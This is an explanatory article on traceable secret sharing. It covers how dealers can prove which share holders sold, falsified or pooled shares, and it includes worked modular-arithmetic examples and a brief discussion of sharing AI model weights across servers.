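# Traceable and Accountable Secret Sharing: Holding Share Holders to Account for Leaks, Cheating and Collusion

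## Secret sharing and the three kinds of misconduct by share holders

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting a secret, such as an encryption key or a confidential file, into pieces called shares. The secret's owner, called the dealer, makes the shares and gives one to each holder. The holders are typically servers that belong to different organisations. Any t holders can combine their shares to recover the secret, where t is called the threshold, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

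Secret sharing protects a secret against small groups of servers, but it does nothing about a server that sells its share, feeds false numbers into a joint computation, or colludes with enough other servers to recover the secret privately. A dealer who suspects any of this usually has no proof. Cryptographers have therefore built several kinds of scheme in which misconduct leaves evidence strong enough to convince an outsider who saw none of it. This outsider, called the judge, might be a court or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds deposits and pays them out by fixed rules).

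### Shamir's scheme

Shamir published the standard construction in 1979, the same year G. R. Blakley published a different one. *How to Share a Secret* starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. This takes 462 padlocks, one for every possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree at most t − 1. The dealer makes the secret the constant term of an otherwise random polynomial of that degree and gives each server one point on the curve.

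The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. Division still works because every nonzero number has an inverse. Modulo 17, for instance, 8 × 15 = 120 = 7 × 17 + 1, so dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15.

In a small example, p = 17, the threshold is t = 3, there are five servers and the secret is 6. The dealer draws two random coefficients, say 2 and 1, which gives the polynomial q(X) = 6 + 2X + X². Shamir evaluated his polynomial at 1, 2, 3 and so on, but any distinct nonzero points will do. This example uses 3, 5, 7, 11 and 14, and each server's point is also its name.

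| Server | q(point) | Share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 + 6 + 9 = 21 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 + 10 + 25 = 41 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 + 14 + 49 = 69 | 1 |
| 11 | 6 + 22 + 121 = 149 | 13 |
| 14 | 6 + 28 + 196 = 230 | 9 |

To recover the secret, three servers compute q(0). There is a formula for this, Lagrange interpolation, which expresses q(0) as a weighted sum of the shares. The weights depend only on the points and not on the shares. For servers 3, 5 and 7 they are:

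- server 3: (5 × 7) / ((5 − 3)(7 − 3)) = 35/8 = 15
- server 5: (3 × 7) / ((3 − 5)(7 − 5)) = 21/(−4) = 16
- server 7: (3 × 5) / ((3 − 7)(5 − 7)) = 15/8 = 4

The sum is 15 × 4 + 16 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 176, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17, so the secret is 6. Any other three servers get the same answer with different weights.

Now suppose only servers 3 and 5 put their shares together. They know the first two terms of the sum, which come to 172, or 2 modulo 17. Writing y for the share they lack, they know that the secret equals 2 + 4y. If y is 1 the secret is 6, if y is 2 it is 10, if y is 8 it is 0. As y runs from 0 to 16, the expression takes every value from 0 to 16 exactly once. The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly, so all 17 cases are equally compatible with what the two servers hold, and unlimited computing power would not help them. (The dealer does have to allow 0 as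 the coefficient of X². Otherwise servers 3 and 5 could rule out the secret 8, the one value for which their two points lie on a straight line through it.)

Each share is as large as the secret. The dealer cuts a long secret into blocks and shares each block separately, so a server's share of a large file is just as large as the file. The dealer can refresh the shares at any time by drawing a new polynomial with the same constant term. Shamir recommended doing this often, so that shares exposed in separate breaches cannot be combined. Refreshing limits the damage from a leak but does not identify who leaked.

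### Computing on shares, and why a developer might share a model

Servers can also compute on a secret without reassembling it, which is called multi-party computation (MPC). They can add two secrets without communicating, because if each server adds its shares of the two, the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder. When each server multiplies its two shares, the products lie on a polynomial of degree 4 instead of 2, so recovering the result would take all five servers. To reduce the degree, the servers use a random number r that none of them knows, shared once with a polynomial of degree 4 and once with a polynomial of degree 2. They subtract their degree-4 shares of r from their shares of the product, openly reconstruct the difference (which reveals nothing, since r masks it), and add it to their degree-2 shares of r to get degree-2 shares of the product. Any computation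 can be built from additions and multiplications. With five servers and a threshold of 3, the method keeps the secrets hidden from any two servers that follow the protocol but pool what they see. Protecting against servers that break the protocol requires additional mechanisms.

The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are one candidate for such treatment. They are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer may still want to run the model on somebody else's machines. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) describes economic pressure on model owners to move computation from well-protected clouds to less secure devices, where theft is a more acute risk. Its method splits each weight matrix between one trusted party and one untrusted party, so the developer still has to run a trusted machine. *Federated Inference* (Seo,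 Catak and colleagues, 2026) goes further and divides each owner's model among several computing parties, none of which holds all of it. It uses additive sharing, in which the shares of a weight sum to that weight and all of them are needed to recover it, so the threshold equals the number of servers. Running a model on shares requires multi-party computation (MPC), which *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes as difficult to scale to large language models because of the communication and computation it demands.

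Both designs rest on assumptions about conduct. Seo and colleagues assume that collusion is bounded, so that no single entity sees all the sensitive assets. *Silenzio* (2025) points out that a client of several servers must trust them not to collude, and that this is hard to guarantee when the servers belong to the same organisation or jurisdiction. Renting five machines from five tenants of one data-centre company may therefore give a developer little protection against collusion. *Silenzio* avoids the problem by using a single server and encrypted data.

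### Sale, deviation and silent pooling

Different kinds of misconduct by servers against a dealer leave different traces, so a method that detects one kind may be useless against another.

**Sale of shares.** A server, or a group of fewer than t servers, sells its shares to an outsider. The sellers cannot recover the secret themselves, but the buyer can after collecting t shares in total, whether by buying from separate sellers or through a breach elsewhere. The sale leaves the buyer with either the shares or a program that uses them.

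**Deviation** occurs when a server departs from the prescribed steps of a joint computation. Suppose servers 3, 5 and 11 reconstruct the secret, with weights 13, 10 and 12, and server 11 sends 12 instead of its true share, 13. The others then compute the secret as 11 instead of 6. They cannot notice the error, because any three values fit some parabola. If all five servers had sent values, the four honest shares would have fitted a single parabola and server 11's value would not, which would have exposed it. Even then, the honest servers could not prove to a judge what happened, since server 11 could claim that it sent 13 and that the others altered the message.

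A party that deviates from the protocol can steal information as well as corrupt the result. *SONNI* (2025) examines a related arrangement, in which an outside server runs a provider's model on encrypted data. This arrangement is private as long as everyone follows the protocol, but in what the paper calls the Silver Platter attack, a server that deviates even slightly can leak the model's parameters without detection.

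In **silent pooling**, at least t servers combine their shares outside the protocol while sending only correct messages within it. For example, the operators of servers 3, 5 and 11 compute 13 × 4 + 10 × 7 + 12 × 13 = 278, which is 6 modulo 17, on one operator's laptop. Nobody has bought anything, and there may be no program for an investigator to seize.

Most of the difficulty in this field comes from the last case, silent pooling. Share holders who pool their shares don't have to deal with a buyer who might be the dealer's agent, as in a sale, or send a wrong message, as in a deviation from the protocol.

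### Why an ordinary share proves nothing

Selling shares is harder to punish than it looks, because a leaked share does not necessarily come from the server that held it. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) uses a story to show why.

Alice, the dealer, has split a proprietary dataset into shares held by n cloud providers. Trudy, a collector, wants the dataset and publishes an advertisement offering $100 to every provider that submits a disguised version of its share. The advertisement contains a function for each provider, f₁ to fₙ, and a program, called a reconstruction box, that recovers the secret from the outputs of those functions once enough providers have submitted them. Provider i sends only fᵢ(shareᵢ), never the share itself. Trudy can check that the submitted values are valid, for instance by testing whether they fit a single polynomial.

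Bob runs one of the providers and is under pressure from bigger rivals. He could use the $100, but a lawsuit from Alice would ruin him, so he studies the advertisement and concludes that she could never prove anything. He also reasons, as every provider can, that if he is the only seller, Trudy learns nothing and no harm is done, and if many others sell, Trudy gets the dataset anyway and refusing would only lose him the money.

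Bob is confident for two reasons. One is that a leaked share can be disguised. In the example modulo 17, server 7's plain share is the pair (7, 1), and the 7 identifies its holder. But a collector who knows that she will combine servers 3, 5 and 7 can instead ask each server for its share already multiplied by its weight. She gets 9, 10 and 4, which add up to 23, or 6 modulo 17. The number 4 alone does not identify its holder. A more sophisticated function could encrypt the share so that only the reconstruction box can decrypt it, and Trudy could scramble the box's code to make it hard to analyse.

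The other reason applies even when the leaked share isn't disguised. Suppose investigators find the pair (7, 1) on Trudy's disk. Server 7 may have sold it, but Alice chose the polynomial and knows every share, so she could have written the pair herself to collect damages from an innocent company. The judge can't tell which happened. The same problem applies to fᵢ(shareᵢ), which Alice can compute as easily as Bob can.

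Alice and Bob could generate his share through a two-party computation that delivers it only to him. Alice then could not forge the share, provided it has enough randomness of its own. But Trudy may design her functions to remove the part of the share that identifies Bob and keep only what reconstruction requires, and Goyal and colleagues note that it is no longer clear whether Alice can trace anyone at all. A working scheme has to give the dealer enough information to identify the seller but not enough to frame an honest server (protection against framing is called non-imputability).

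### The precedent in pay television

The idea of tracing a leak through the program that exploits it goes back at least to *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994), which describes how to find the source when somebody leaks data that many parties may legitimately use. Its leading example is pay television. A broadcaster encrypts its programme and gives each subscriber a different set of decryption keys. Traitorous subscribers may mix their keys to build a pirate decoder, and the tracing procedure examines the decoder to find at least one of them.

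Shares are harder to trace than decoder keys. A pirate decoder contains the stolen keys, so an investigator can feed it as many specially made broadcasts as necessary and watch how it responds. Trudy's reconstruction box contains no shares, so the evidence is in the disguised shares that go into it, and the investigator has only the one batch that the servers submitted. A simple traceable scheme for broadcasting can be built from any public-key encryption, and research there has focused on efficiency, whereas Goyal and colleagues had to show that tracing was possible at all for secret sharing.

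Tracing has the same weakness in both settings. A television traitor can decrypt the programme at home and stream it anonymously, and examining decoders will not identify him. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and regard tracing more as a deterrent than as foolproof security. In their setting, t servers that are willing to cooperate can likewise run a joint protocol to reconstruct the secret without Trudy. Goyal and colleagues leave this case to future work.

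Other researchers have since addressed that case by turning the conspirators against one another. Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk introduced secret sharing with snitching in 2024. According to IACR (2025), the news service of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, every leak of the secret produces a proof that some party took part, so long as no large coalition of mutually trusting parties exists. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study protocols in which a colluder can submit a proof against its co-conspirators. Two older families of methods address deviation. Covert security with public verifiability catches a cheat with a known probability and produces a certificate that anyone can check, while identifiable abort ensures that a culprit is identified if the computation fails.

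| Misconduct | In the example modulo 17 | Methods aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares by fewer than t servers | Server 7 sells (7, 1), plain or in disguise | Traceable secret sharing |
| Deviation during a joint computation | Server 11 sends 12 instead of 13 | Covert security with public verifiability; identifiable abort |
| Silent pooling by t or more servers | Servers 3, 5 and 11 compute 6 in private | Secret sharing with snitching; rewards for informers |

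## The first traceable scheme and evidence a dealer cannot forge

In the story of Trudy's advertisement, Alice cannot prove anything against Bob because she could have fabricated any evidence she finds. Goyal and colleagues' 2021 scheme gives each server strings of random bits that Alice never sees, and requires them to reconstruct the secret. A server that wants Trudy's $100 has to submit something that depends on its strings. Alice can then extract one of the strings from Trudy's materials and show it to a judge, who can check that it belongs to Bob.

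### Traceability and non-imputability

An ordinary scheme has one algorithm for sharing and one for reconstructing. A traceable scheme adds Trace, which the dealer runs, and Judge, which the outsider runs. Trace takes the collector functions f₁ to fₙ, the values f₁(share₁) to fₙ(shareₙ) that the servers submitted, and the dealer's records from the sharing. If a server submitted nothing, its function is a constant function. Trace can also run the reconstruction box many times on inputs of its choice. It outputs the name of one server and a piece of evidence. Judge checks the evidence against the dealer's records and returns guilty or not guilty.

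Alice therefore has suspects from the start, because each submitted value comes with the function that produced it. What she lacks is proof.

The definition of **traceability** covers any reconstruction box that behaves differently for two possible secrets, s₀ and s₁, even if it doesn't output the secret. Suppose a box outputs 0 in 80% of cases when the servers hold shares of s₀ and in 30% of cases when they hold shares of s₁. The difference, 0.5, is the box's advantage ε. A box that always recovers the secret has an advantage of 1, since one can make it output 0 for s₀ and 1 for anything else. A scheme is traceable if, for every box with an advantage of at least ε, Trace finds evidence that Judge accepts with at least some stated probability δ(ε).

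Fewer than t shares reveal essentially nothing about the secret, so no box has a noticeable advantage until at least t servers have submitted. The definition's guarantee applies only from that point, so it doesn't ensure that Alice can convict Bob if he is the only seller.

**Non-imputability** protects the servers by requiring that a dealer with realistic computing power, even one who has the shares of all the other servers, has only a negligible chance of producing evidence that convicts an honest server. The formal definition covers only a dealer who distributes the shares honestly and starts cheating afterwards. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that the existing traceable schemes assume that all distributed shares are valid.

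Either property is easy to get alone. Alice can recognise a plain Shamir share, but she can also forge it. She cannot forge a serial number that only Bob knows, but Trudy's function can leave it out. The evidence must therefore be something that Alice does not know and Trudy cannot remove.

### Hiding each bit of a share

The construction relies on the inner product of two strings of bits. The inner product is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For example, the third position is the only one where 1011 and 0110 both have a 1, so their inner product is 1.

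Goyal and colleagues hide each bit of a server's Shamir share as the inner product of a string L, which only the server knows, and a mask R, which the dealer knows. Bob has L but not R, so he cannot work out his own Shamir share. The trick with the serial number therefore fails, because he has no bare share to send to Trudy. The servers hold shares of the masks, so any t of them together can recover the masks.

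The strings have length λ, the security parameter, which is typically 128. The dealer shares a λ-bit secret as follows.

1. The dealer splits the secret by Shamir's method with threshold t. The arithmetic uses a number system with 2^λ elements instead of remainders modulo a prime, so that each share is a string of λ bits.
2. For each bit position, the dealer draws another random polynomial p of degree at most t − 1. Every server i has two fixed public points, αᵢ and βᵢ. The value p(βᵢ) is the mask for that bit of server i's share, and the value p(αᵢ) is the piece that server i receives.
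3. The dealer and the server run a secure two-party computation, in which each supplies private inputs and learns only its own prescribed output. The computation draws a random L whose inner product with the mask equals the bit. The server receives L and its piece p(αᵢ). The dealer receives the image of L under a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, together with the server's digital signature on that image.

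Suppose the strings have four bits, the mask is 0110, and the bit to hide is 1. Eight of the sixteen possible strings have an inner product of 1 with this mask, and the computation picks one of them, say 1011. A mask of 0000 would have an inner product of 0 with every string, so the dealer redraws the polynomial until all the masks are nonzero.

To reconstruct the secret, t servers combine their pieces, interpolate each polynomial p, read off the masks and compute the inner products. This gives them t Shamir shares, from which they interpolate the secret as usual. A server that revealed its L strings in the process would be giving others evidence against itself, so in Goyal and colleagues' protocol for delegated computation, the servers publish the pieces first and then only the finished Shamir shares.

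The evidence against server i is a preimage of any image that server i signed, meaning a string that the one-way function maps to that image. The judge computes the string's image and checks that server i signed it. The dealer can't make up such a string, because all she knows about L is one bit, its inner product with the mask. That halves the number of candidates from 2^128 to 2^127, and a one-way function remains hard to reverse when a single bit leaks.

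The signature is useful as evidence only if the judge knows whose key made it. The scheme therefore needs a public-key infrastructure, a trusted register of which public key belongs to which server. Goyal and colleagues think any traceable scheme needs one, because a server could otherwise deny sending the image. They also offer a substitute, in which the dealer and the server jointly sign a record of the sharing afterward. Both requirements seem easy to meet for companies that already have a service contract.

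### Recovering a string from one-bit answers

Trace must now recover a 128-bit string from a submitted value that may be encrypted, using a box that outputs one bit at a time and is often wrong. It does this with Goldreich-Levin decoding (1989).

Suppose a device contains a hidden string x and answers every query y with the inner product of x and y. If the device never errs, recovering x is easy. The query 1000 returns the first bit of x, 0100 returns the second, and so on. If the device errs on some queries, this method no longer works, because the device may err on exactly the queries the method uses.

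*Lecture 3* (Srinivasan and Nekriach, 2023), the notes to a course taught by one of the scheme's inventors, describes the way around this, which is to query the device on both a random string r and r with its first bit flipped. The two correct answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the queries are 0110 and 1110 and the correct answers are 1 and 0, so the first bit is 1. Each query on its own is a uniformly random string, so the device is right on each as often as it is on strings overall. If it is right on more than three quarters of all strings, both answers are right more than half of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r determines the bit.

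If a device is right only 51% of the time, two error rates of 49% can add up to 98%. *Lecture 4* (Srinivasan and Shah, 2023) solves this by guessing one of the two answers instead of asking the device for it. The decoder picks ten random strings and guesses their inner products with x. Adding strings together bit by bit, modulo 2, also adds their inner products, so ten correct guesses give the correct answers for all 1,023 combinations of the ten strings. The decoder then queries only the flipped versions. The combinations aren't fully independent, but any two of them are, which is enough for the majority vote to work. There are only 1,024 ways to guess ten bits, so the decoder can try them all and recognise the right result by applying the one-way function and comparing the images.

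### Turning the box into such a device

Trudy's box doesn't compute inner products on request. To make it do so, Trace uses a hybrid argument, a standard tool in cryptographic proofs. It builds a chain of situations from one end point to the other, with a small change at each step. The differences in the box's behaviour along the chain add up to at least the difference between the ends, so a box with advantage ε must have an advantage of at least ε/k at one or more of the k steps.

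Here the chain changes shares of s₀ into shares of s₁, one server at a time. The first t − 1 servers can keep the same Shamir shares, since any t − 1 shares are consistent with both secrets. With five servers and a threshold of 4, only the shares of servers 4 and 5 have to change. If the box's advantage is 0.5, it distinguishes the shares before and after at least one of these two changes with an advantage of at least 0.25. The server whose share changed there must have submitted some information about its share, because if its function were constant, changing its share would not change what the box receives.

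Within one server's share, the chain changes one bit at a time. Trace cannot deliberately switch a hidden bit from 0 to 1, because finding a mask with the right inner product requires L, which Trace does not have. It can, however, replace the mask with a fresh random one, which makes the hidden bit random. The chain therefore turns the bits of the old share into random bits in λ steps, then turns those into the bits of the new share in another λ steps. For λ = 128, that makes 256 steps per server.

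The scheme shares the masks by polynomials so that Trace can change the mask without changing Bob's submitted value. Bob's share contains the piece p(αᵢ) but not the mask p(βᵢ). Many polynomials pass through that piece, and Trace can find one that gives any chosen mask at βᵢ. It then makes matching new shares for all the other servers, applies their collector functions to those shares, and gives the box the results along with Bob's submitted value.

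To answer a decoder's query y, Trace uses y as the mask. It picks a value for the hidden bit, say 0, and chooses the other servers' Shamir shares to fit Bob's if his bit is 0. If the box behaves as it does before the step, Trace answers 0, and otherwise it answers 1. At a step where the box reacts, these answers are right somewhat more than half the time, and the decoder can recover L from them. Trace then compares the image of the recovered value with the image in Alice's records and names Bob only if they match. If tracing fails, Trace accuses no one.

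The number of queries depends heavily on how reliable the box is. If exactly t servers submit and the box reconstructs faithfully from their values, a wrong bit in a share yields a wrong secret, so every answer is correct and 128 queries recover a string. For less reliable boxes, the theorem guarantees only that the number of queries grows no faster than some polynomial in λ and 1/ε, and that polynomial is steep. With five servers, λ = 128 and an advantage of 0.5, Trace may have to exploit a reaction so small that the answers are right only 50.004% of the time. Recovering one string then takes about ten trillion runs of the box under the formula from the lecture notes, which was not optimized to reduce that number. A collector who deliberately makes her box unreliable loses part of what she paid for, but she also makes tracing take far more runs.

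### How often tracing succeeds, and what it costs

Trace can fail no matter how many times it runs the box, because it has only one genuine value from each server. For example, a box might respond to only half of all possible shares. If Bob's share is in the other half, running the box again doesn't help.

The simplest analysis gives a success probability of around ε/(nλ), which is tiny. Goyal and colleagues removed the factor λ by counting all λ of Bob's strings, since any one of them is enough to convict him. To remove the factor n, they needed catching one server to be independent of catching another. In their first version, all the servers used the same mask for a given bit position, which linked these events. With a separate mask for each server, any two servers involve four values of the polynomial p, a piece and a mask for each server. Four values are independent only if the polynomial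 has degree at least 3, which is why the theorem requires a threshold of at least 4.

The final tracing probability is Ω(a/(1 + b)), where a = nε/(n − t + 1) and b = (n − 1)ε/(n − t + 1). The Ω means "at least some constant times this". For n = 5, t = 4 and ε = 0.5, a is 2.5/2 = 1.25 and b is 2/2 = 1, so the expression is 1.25/2 = 0.625. This leaves out the constant, so it is not a guaranteed probability. The formal theorem gives an explicit bound, which for the same case approaches 0.417 as Trace makes more queries.

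| Advantage of the box (n = 5, t = 4) | a/(1 + b), without the constant | Limit of the explicit bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.208 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.625 |

These lower limits hold for every possible box, and a particular box may be much easier to trace. But even if Trudy's box works perfectly, the proof leaves open a chance of more than a third that the providers who sold to her go untraced.

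Convicting several sellers is harder. No method can guarantee naming more than t of them, because a box that receives more values than it needs can ignore the extra ones. Goyal and colleagues show how to name t − 1 with probability roughly (ε/(n − t + 1)) to the power t − 1. In the example this is 0.25³, or one in 64, again ignoring constant factors.

Groups of up to t − 1 servers can also pool their shares and submit a single value computed from all of them. The basic construction fails against such groups because Trace has to hold every member's pieces and masks fixed, which can determine the polynomial completely and leave no freedom to choose a new mask. Using a separate set of polynomials for each server solves this. With five servers, this makes the shares three times as large, and the tracing probability is on the order of ε/(n − t + 1), or 0.25 in the example.

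The shares are large because every bit of the secret requires a string L and a piece of a mask. For λ = 128, each server stores 128 pairs of 128-bit strings, which take up 4,096 bytes for a 16-byte secret, or 256 times its size. The factor is the same for longer secrets, so a 100-gigabyte file would take up 25.6 terabytes on every server. Hoffmann, in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, calls the construction impractical for this reason. She credits Boneh, Partap and Rotem with the first practical schemes. Shares in those schemes are only twice the size of the secret, and the model assumes the leaked shares are built into the box.

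The scheme's size is not a problem for an encryption key, which takes only 4 kilobytes per server. For a large dataset like Alice's, the size probably rules the scheme out unless she encrypts the dataset and shares only the key. The servers would then hold shares of the key, not of the data, and anyone who obtained the key and the encrypted file could read the whole dataset.

### What the investigator has to get hold of

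Trace needs the collector functions because it applies them to the new shares it makes for the other servers. It also needs the values the servers submitted, because the box contains no shares of its own.

Goyal and colleagues suggest several ways Alice might get this material. Trudy may have been working for her from the start, or may later sell everything to her anonymously. The police may also catch Trudy and produce her files in court. These are plausible, but a careful collector would delete the submitted values as soon as she had the secret, leaving Alice nothing to trace. Bob, however, can't check whether Trudy has deleted anything or whom she works for. Once he has sent his value, he depends on her discretion indefinitely, whereas under Shamir's scheme he could have sent it directly to Alice without giving her proof against him.

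Trudy's functions could take as input everything a server saw during the sharing, including the messages of the two-party computation, and not only its shares. According to Goyal and colleagues, the construction withstands this as well.

It does not cover a collector who asks for no separate values. Trudy and the servers could run a joint protocol that takes the shares as private inputs and reveals only the secret, and only to her. Each server's messages would then depend on the other servers' messages, so an investigator would have no value f(share) to hold fixed while changing everything else, and the whole method depends on that evidence. Such a protocol is harder for Trudy to arrange than an advertisement, since at least t servers have to take part in the same computation.

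## Tracing a reconstruction program by querying it

Under the 2021 scheme, a collector can prevent tracing by deleting the values she has bought. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) deals with a different kind of sale, in which servers build their shares into a program and sell copies of it. Alice can buy a copy, feed it inputs and compare the outputs to find out whose shares it contains.

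### The black-box model

A group of f servers, where f is smaller than the threshold t, sells a program called a reconstruction box. The box contains their f shares and outputs the secret when a customer enters t − f more shares. In the example modulo 17, with threshold 3 and secret 6, servers 3 and 5 might sell a box that contains their shares (3, 4) and (5, 7). A customer who has stolen server 7's share enters (7, 1) and gets 6.

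The tracer can run the box on any inputs but doesn't look inside, which cryptographers call black-box access. This restriction is realistic because the sellers can scramble the code, or keep the box on their own machine and sell answers online. Unlike the investigator in the 2021 scheme, the tracer needs no collector functions or submitted values. The tracer can easily work out the number of sellers, f, because the box takes t − f inputs.

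The goal is more ambitious than in 2021. As Hoffmann restates the definition, tracing succeeds only if it names all f sellers, accuses nobody else and produces a proof the judge accepts.

No method can do this once f reaches t. Three servers can reconstruct the secret themselves and sell a program that prints 6 whatever the customer enters. Servers 3, 5 and 11 could write the same program as servers 5, 7 and 14, so there is no way to tell from the program which three wrote it. The 2021 definition has the opposite limit, since its guarantee applies only when there are at least t sellers.

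### Why the points have to be random and secret

The tracer has to test the box with made-up shares. A genuine third share makes the box output 6 whichever two shares it contains, so the output reveals nothing about the sellers. The box must also be unable to distinguish the made-up shares from genuine ones.

This fails if the servers' points are public, as in the example so far. The sellers can program the box to refuse any input whose point isn't on the public list. If the tracer keeps to the list, it will soon enter a point already in the box, say 3. The box then has only two distinct points and can't reconstruct anything, so it may refuse or print nonsense. Hoffmann notes that the definition doesn't specify how a box behaves in this case, which is very likely when the points come from a small set.

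The dealer therefore draws each server's point at random from a very large set, such as the nonzero numbers below a 128-bit prime, and tells the point only to that server. A share now consists of a secret point and a value, so it is twice as long as the secret, or 32 bytes for a 16-byte key. A random test point has practically no chance of matching one that is already in the box.

Made-up shares now look exactly like genuine ones. The points are random in both cases, and so are the values, because the f shares in the box are compatible with every possible secret, and if the dealer chose the secret at random, the other shares can take any values with equal probability. A box therefore works on made-up shares with the same probability as on genuine ones. This argument assumes that the sellers know nothing about the secret beyond their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain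 and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that escape all the earlier tracing guarantees.

### Recovering the leaked points

Suppose the box needs only one more share, (x, y). By Lagrange interpolation, its output is a weighted sum of y and the leaked values, with weights that depend only on the points. If the tracer enters (x, y) and then (x, y + 1), only the y term changes, so the output rises by the weight of y. If the leaked points are x₁ to x_f, this weight is the product of x_k/(x_k − x) for k from 1 to f.

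One such number doesn't reveal the leaked points, but several together do. Turning the fractions upside down gives a polynomial of degree f:

h(X) = the product of (x_k − X)/x_k over all leaked points x_k

Raising y by 1 raises the output by 1/h(x), so each pair of queries gives the tracer one value of the polynomial h. Once the tracer has enough values to determine h, it finds the roots, which are exactly the leaked points.

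The following table shows three rounds of two queries to the box that contains (3, 4) and (5, 7). The tracer randomly chose the points 1, 2 and 4 and the first value in each round.

| Point x | First query and output | Second query and output | Difference | h(x) = 1/difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 6) gives 11 | (1, 7) gives 15 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | (2, 10) gives 3 | (2, 11) gives 8 | 5 | 7 |
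| 4 | (4, 3) gives 3 | (4, 4) gives 5 | 2 | 9 |

All the arithmetic is modulo 17.

There are two leaked points, so h has degree 2. Its constant term is 1, because every fraction in the product equals 1 at X = 0. That leaves two unknowns in h(X) = aX² + bX + 1. The first two rows give a + b = 12 and 4a + 2b = 6. Halving the second equation gives 2a + b = 3, and subtracting the first leaves a = −9, which is 8 modulo 17. Then b is 4, and

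h(X) = 8X² + 4X + 1.

The third row confirms this, since 8 × 16 + 4 × 4 + 1 = 145, which leaves a remainder of 9. The roots are 3 and 5, because h(3) = 85 = 5 × 17 and h(5) = 221 = 13 × 17, so servers 3 and 5 sold the box. With 128-bit numbers the tracer can't try every candidate root, but fast algorithms can find the roots of a polynomial in modular arithmetic.

If the box needs several more shares, the tracer makes them all up and varies the value of only one. The weight is multiplied by an extra fraction for each of the other made-up points. The tracer chose those points, so it can divide the fractions out and continue as before.

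### Boxes that give wrong answers

Sellers may make their box unreliable on purpose. Suppose it reconstructs correctly with probability ε and otherwise prints whatever its makers like.

In that case the tracer shouldn't enter values that are 1 apart. A box that answers correctly only when y is even would be right half of the time, but almost never twice in the same round. The tracer should instead draw both values independently and divide the change in the output by the change in the input. Both answers are then right in at least ε² of the rounds on average, which is a quarter for ε = 0.5.

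If the box gave no answer in any of the other rounds, the tracer could ignore them and get the two values of h it needs from about eight rounds in total. But the box may print plausible wrong numbers instead. It could even imitate a box with different points inside, so that another quarter of the rounds would fit a different polynomial equally well.

Coding theorists have studied this problem for decades in the form of decoding Reed-Solomon codes. A Reed-Solomon code treats a message as the coefficients of a low-degree polynomial and transmits the polynomial's values at many points. The receiver can recover the polynomial even if some values arrive corrupted. The tracer is in the receiver's position, with h as the message and the box's wrong answers as the corruption. Ordinary decoding looks for a single polynomial and generally needs more than half of the values to be right. List decoding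 needs fewer correct values because it returns every polynomial that fits enough of the received values. The tracer finds the roots of each polynomial on the list and keeps the one whose roots match the dealer's records.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem's tracing algorithm uses N = 16fλ/ε⁴ rounds of two queries. For two sellers and a security parameter λ of 128, this gives:

| Probability ε of a correct answer | Rounds |
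|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 65,536 |
| 0.1 | about 41 million |
| 0.01 | about 410 billion |

The fourth power comes from the standard list-decoding algorithm, by Guruswami and Sudan (1999), which finds every polynomial of degree f that fits more than √(fN) of the N values. About ε²N values are correct, and ε²N exceeds √(fN) when N is greater than f/ε⁴. The remaining factor of 16λ is a generous margin that makes failure extremely unlikely. At ε = 0.5, the tracer can expect at least 16,384 correct values, while the algorithm needs only 363.

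As in the 2021 scheme, an unreliable box takes more work to trace. It is also worth less to a customer, who at ε = 0.01 enters valid shares and gets a wrong answer 99 times out of 100.

### Evidence, and who could forge it

The dealer applies a one-way function F to every server's point and gives the list F(x₁) to F(xₙ) to the tracer and the judge. When the tracer finds a root, it applies F to the root and identifies the server by finding the result on the list. The root is the evidence, which the judge checks by applying F to it and comparing the result with the same list.

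Non-imputability follows because a forger would have to reverse F to find an honest server's point. It doesn't help to know the secret and the shares of all the other servers. Those shares determine the polynomial q that the dealer used, but server 7's point could be anywhere on the curve. With public points, any three servers could compute q(7) and plant server 7's share in a box of their own. (The example modulo 17 gives no such protection, since a forger could simply try all 16 nonzero points.)

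The dealer, though, doesn't have to guess the points, having drawn them all. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications*, point out that the scheme assumes a trusted dealer who is separate from a possibly malicious tracer. It therefore protects Bob against a lying investigator but not against a lying Alice, who would collect the damages. The 2021 scheme is stronger here because the dealer never sees the servers' strings. In a commercial dispute, a judge would probably want to know that an independent party drew the points and that Alice never had them.

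Legitimate reconstruction causes a similar problem. When servers hand over their shares to reconstruct the secret, whoever receives the shares learns their points and could later use those points as evidence. The points stay secret only if the servers reconstruct inside a secure computation, or if the dealer issues new shares with new points afterwards.

The tracer learns nothing about the secret from the list of images, because the points do not depend on it. Its queries do, however, reveal the leaked shares. Once the tracer knows that the points are 3 and 5, it can compute all the weights, and every output becomes a linear equation in the two leaked values. Let v and w be the values of servers 3 and 5. The first two rounds in the table give 3v + 11w = 4 and 12v + w = 4, so v = 4 and w = 7. The tracer now holds two shares, one fewer than the threshold, and is no closer to the secret than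 a customer who bought the box.

### Keeping the tracing key away from the sellers

The list of images has to stay hidden from the servers. Hoffmann explains that a box containing the list could apply F to the point in each input and reject any input that doesn't match. It would then answer customers' queries but reject the tracer's. Somebody has to hold the list privately, and the servers have to rely on that person to investigate when a box appears.

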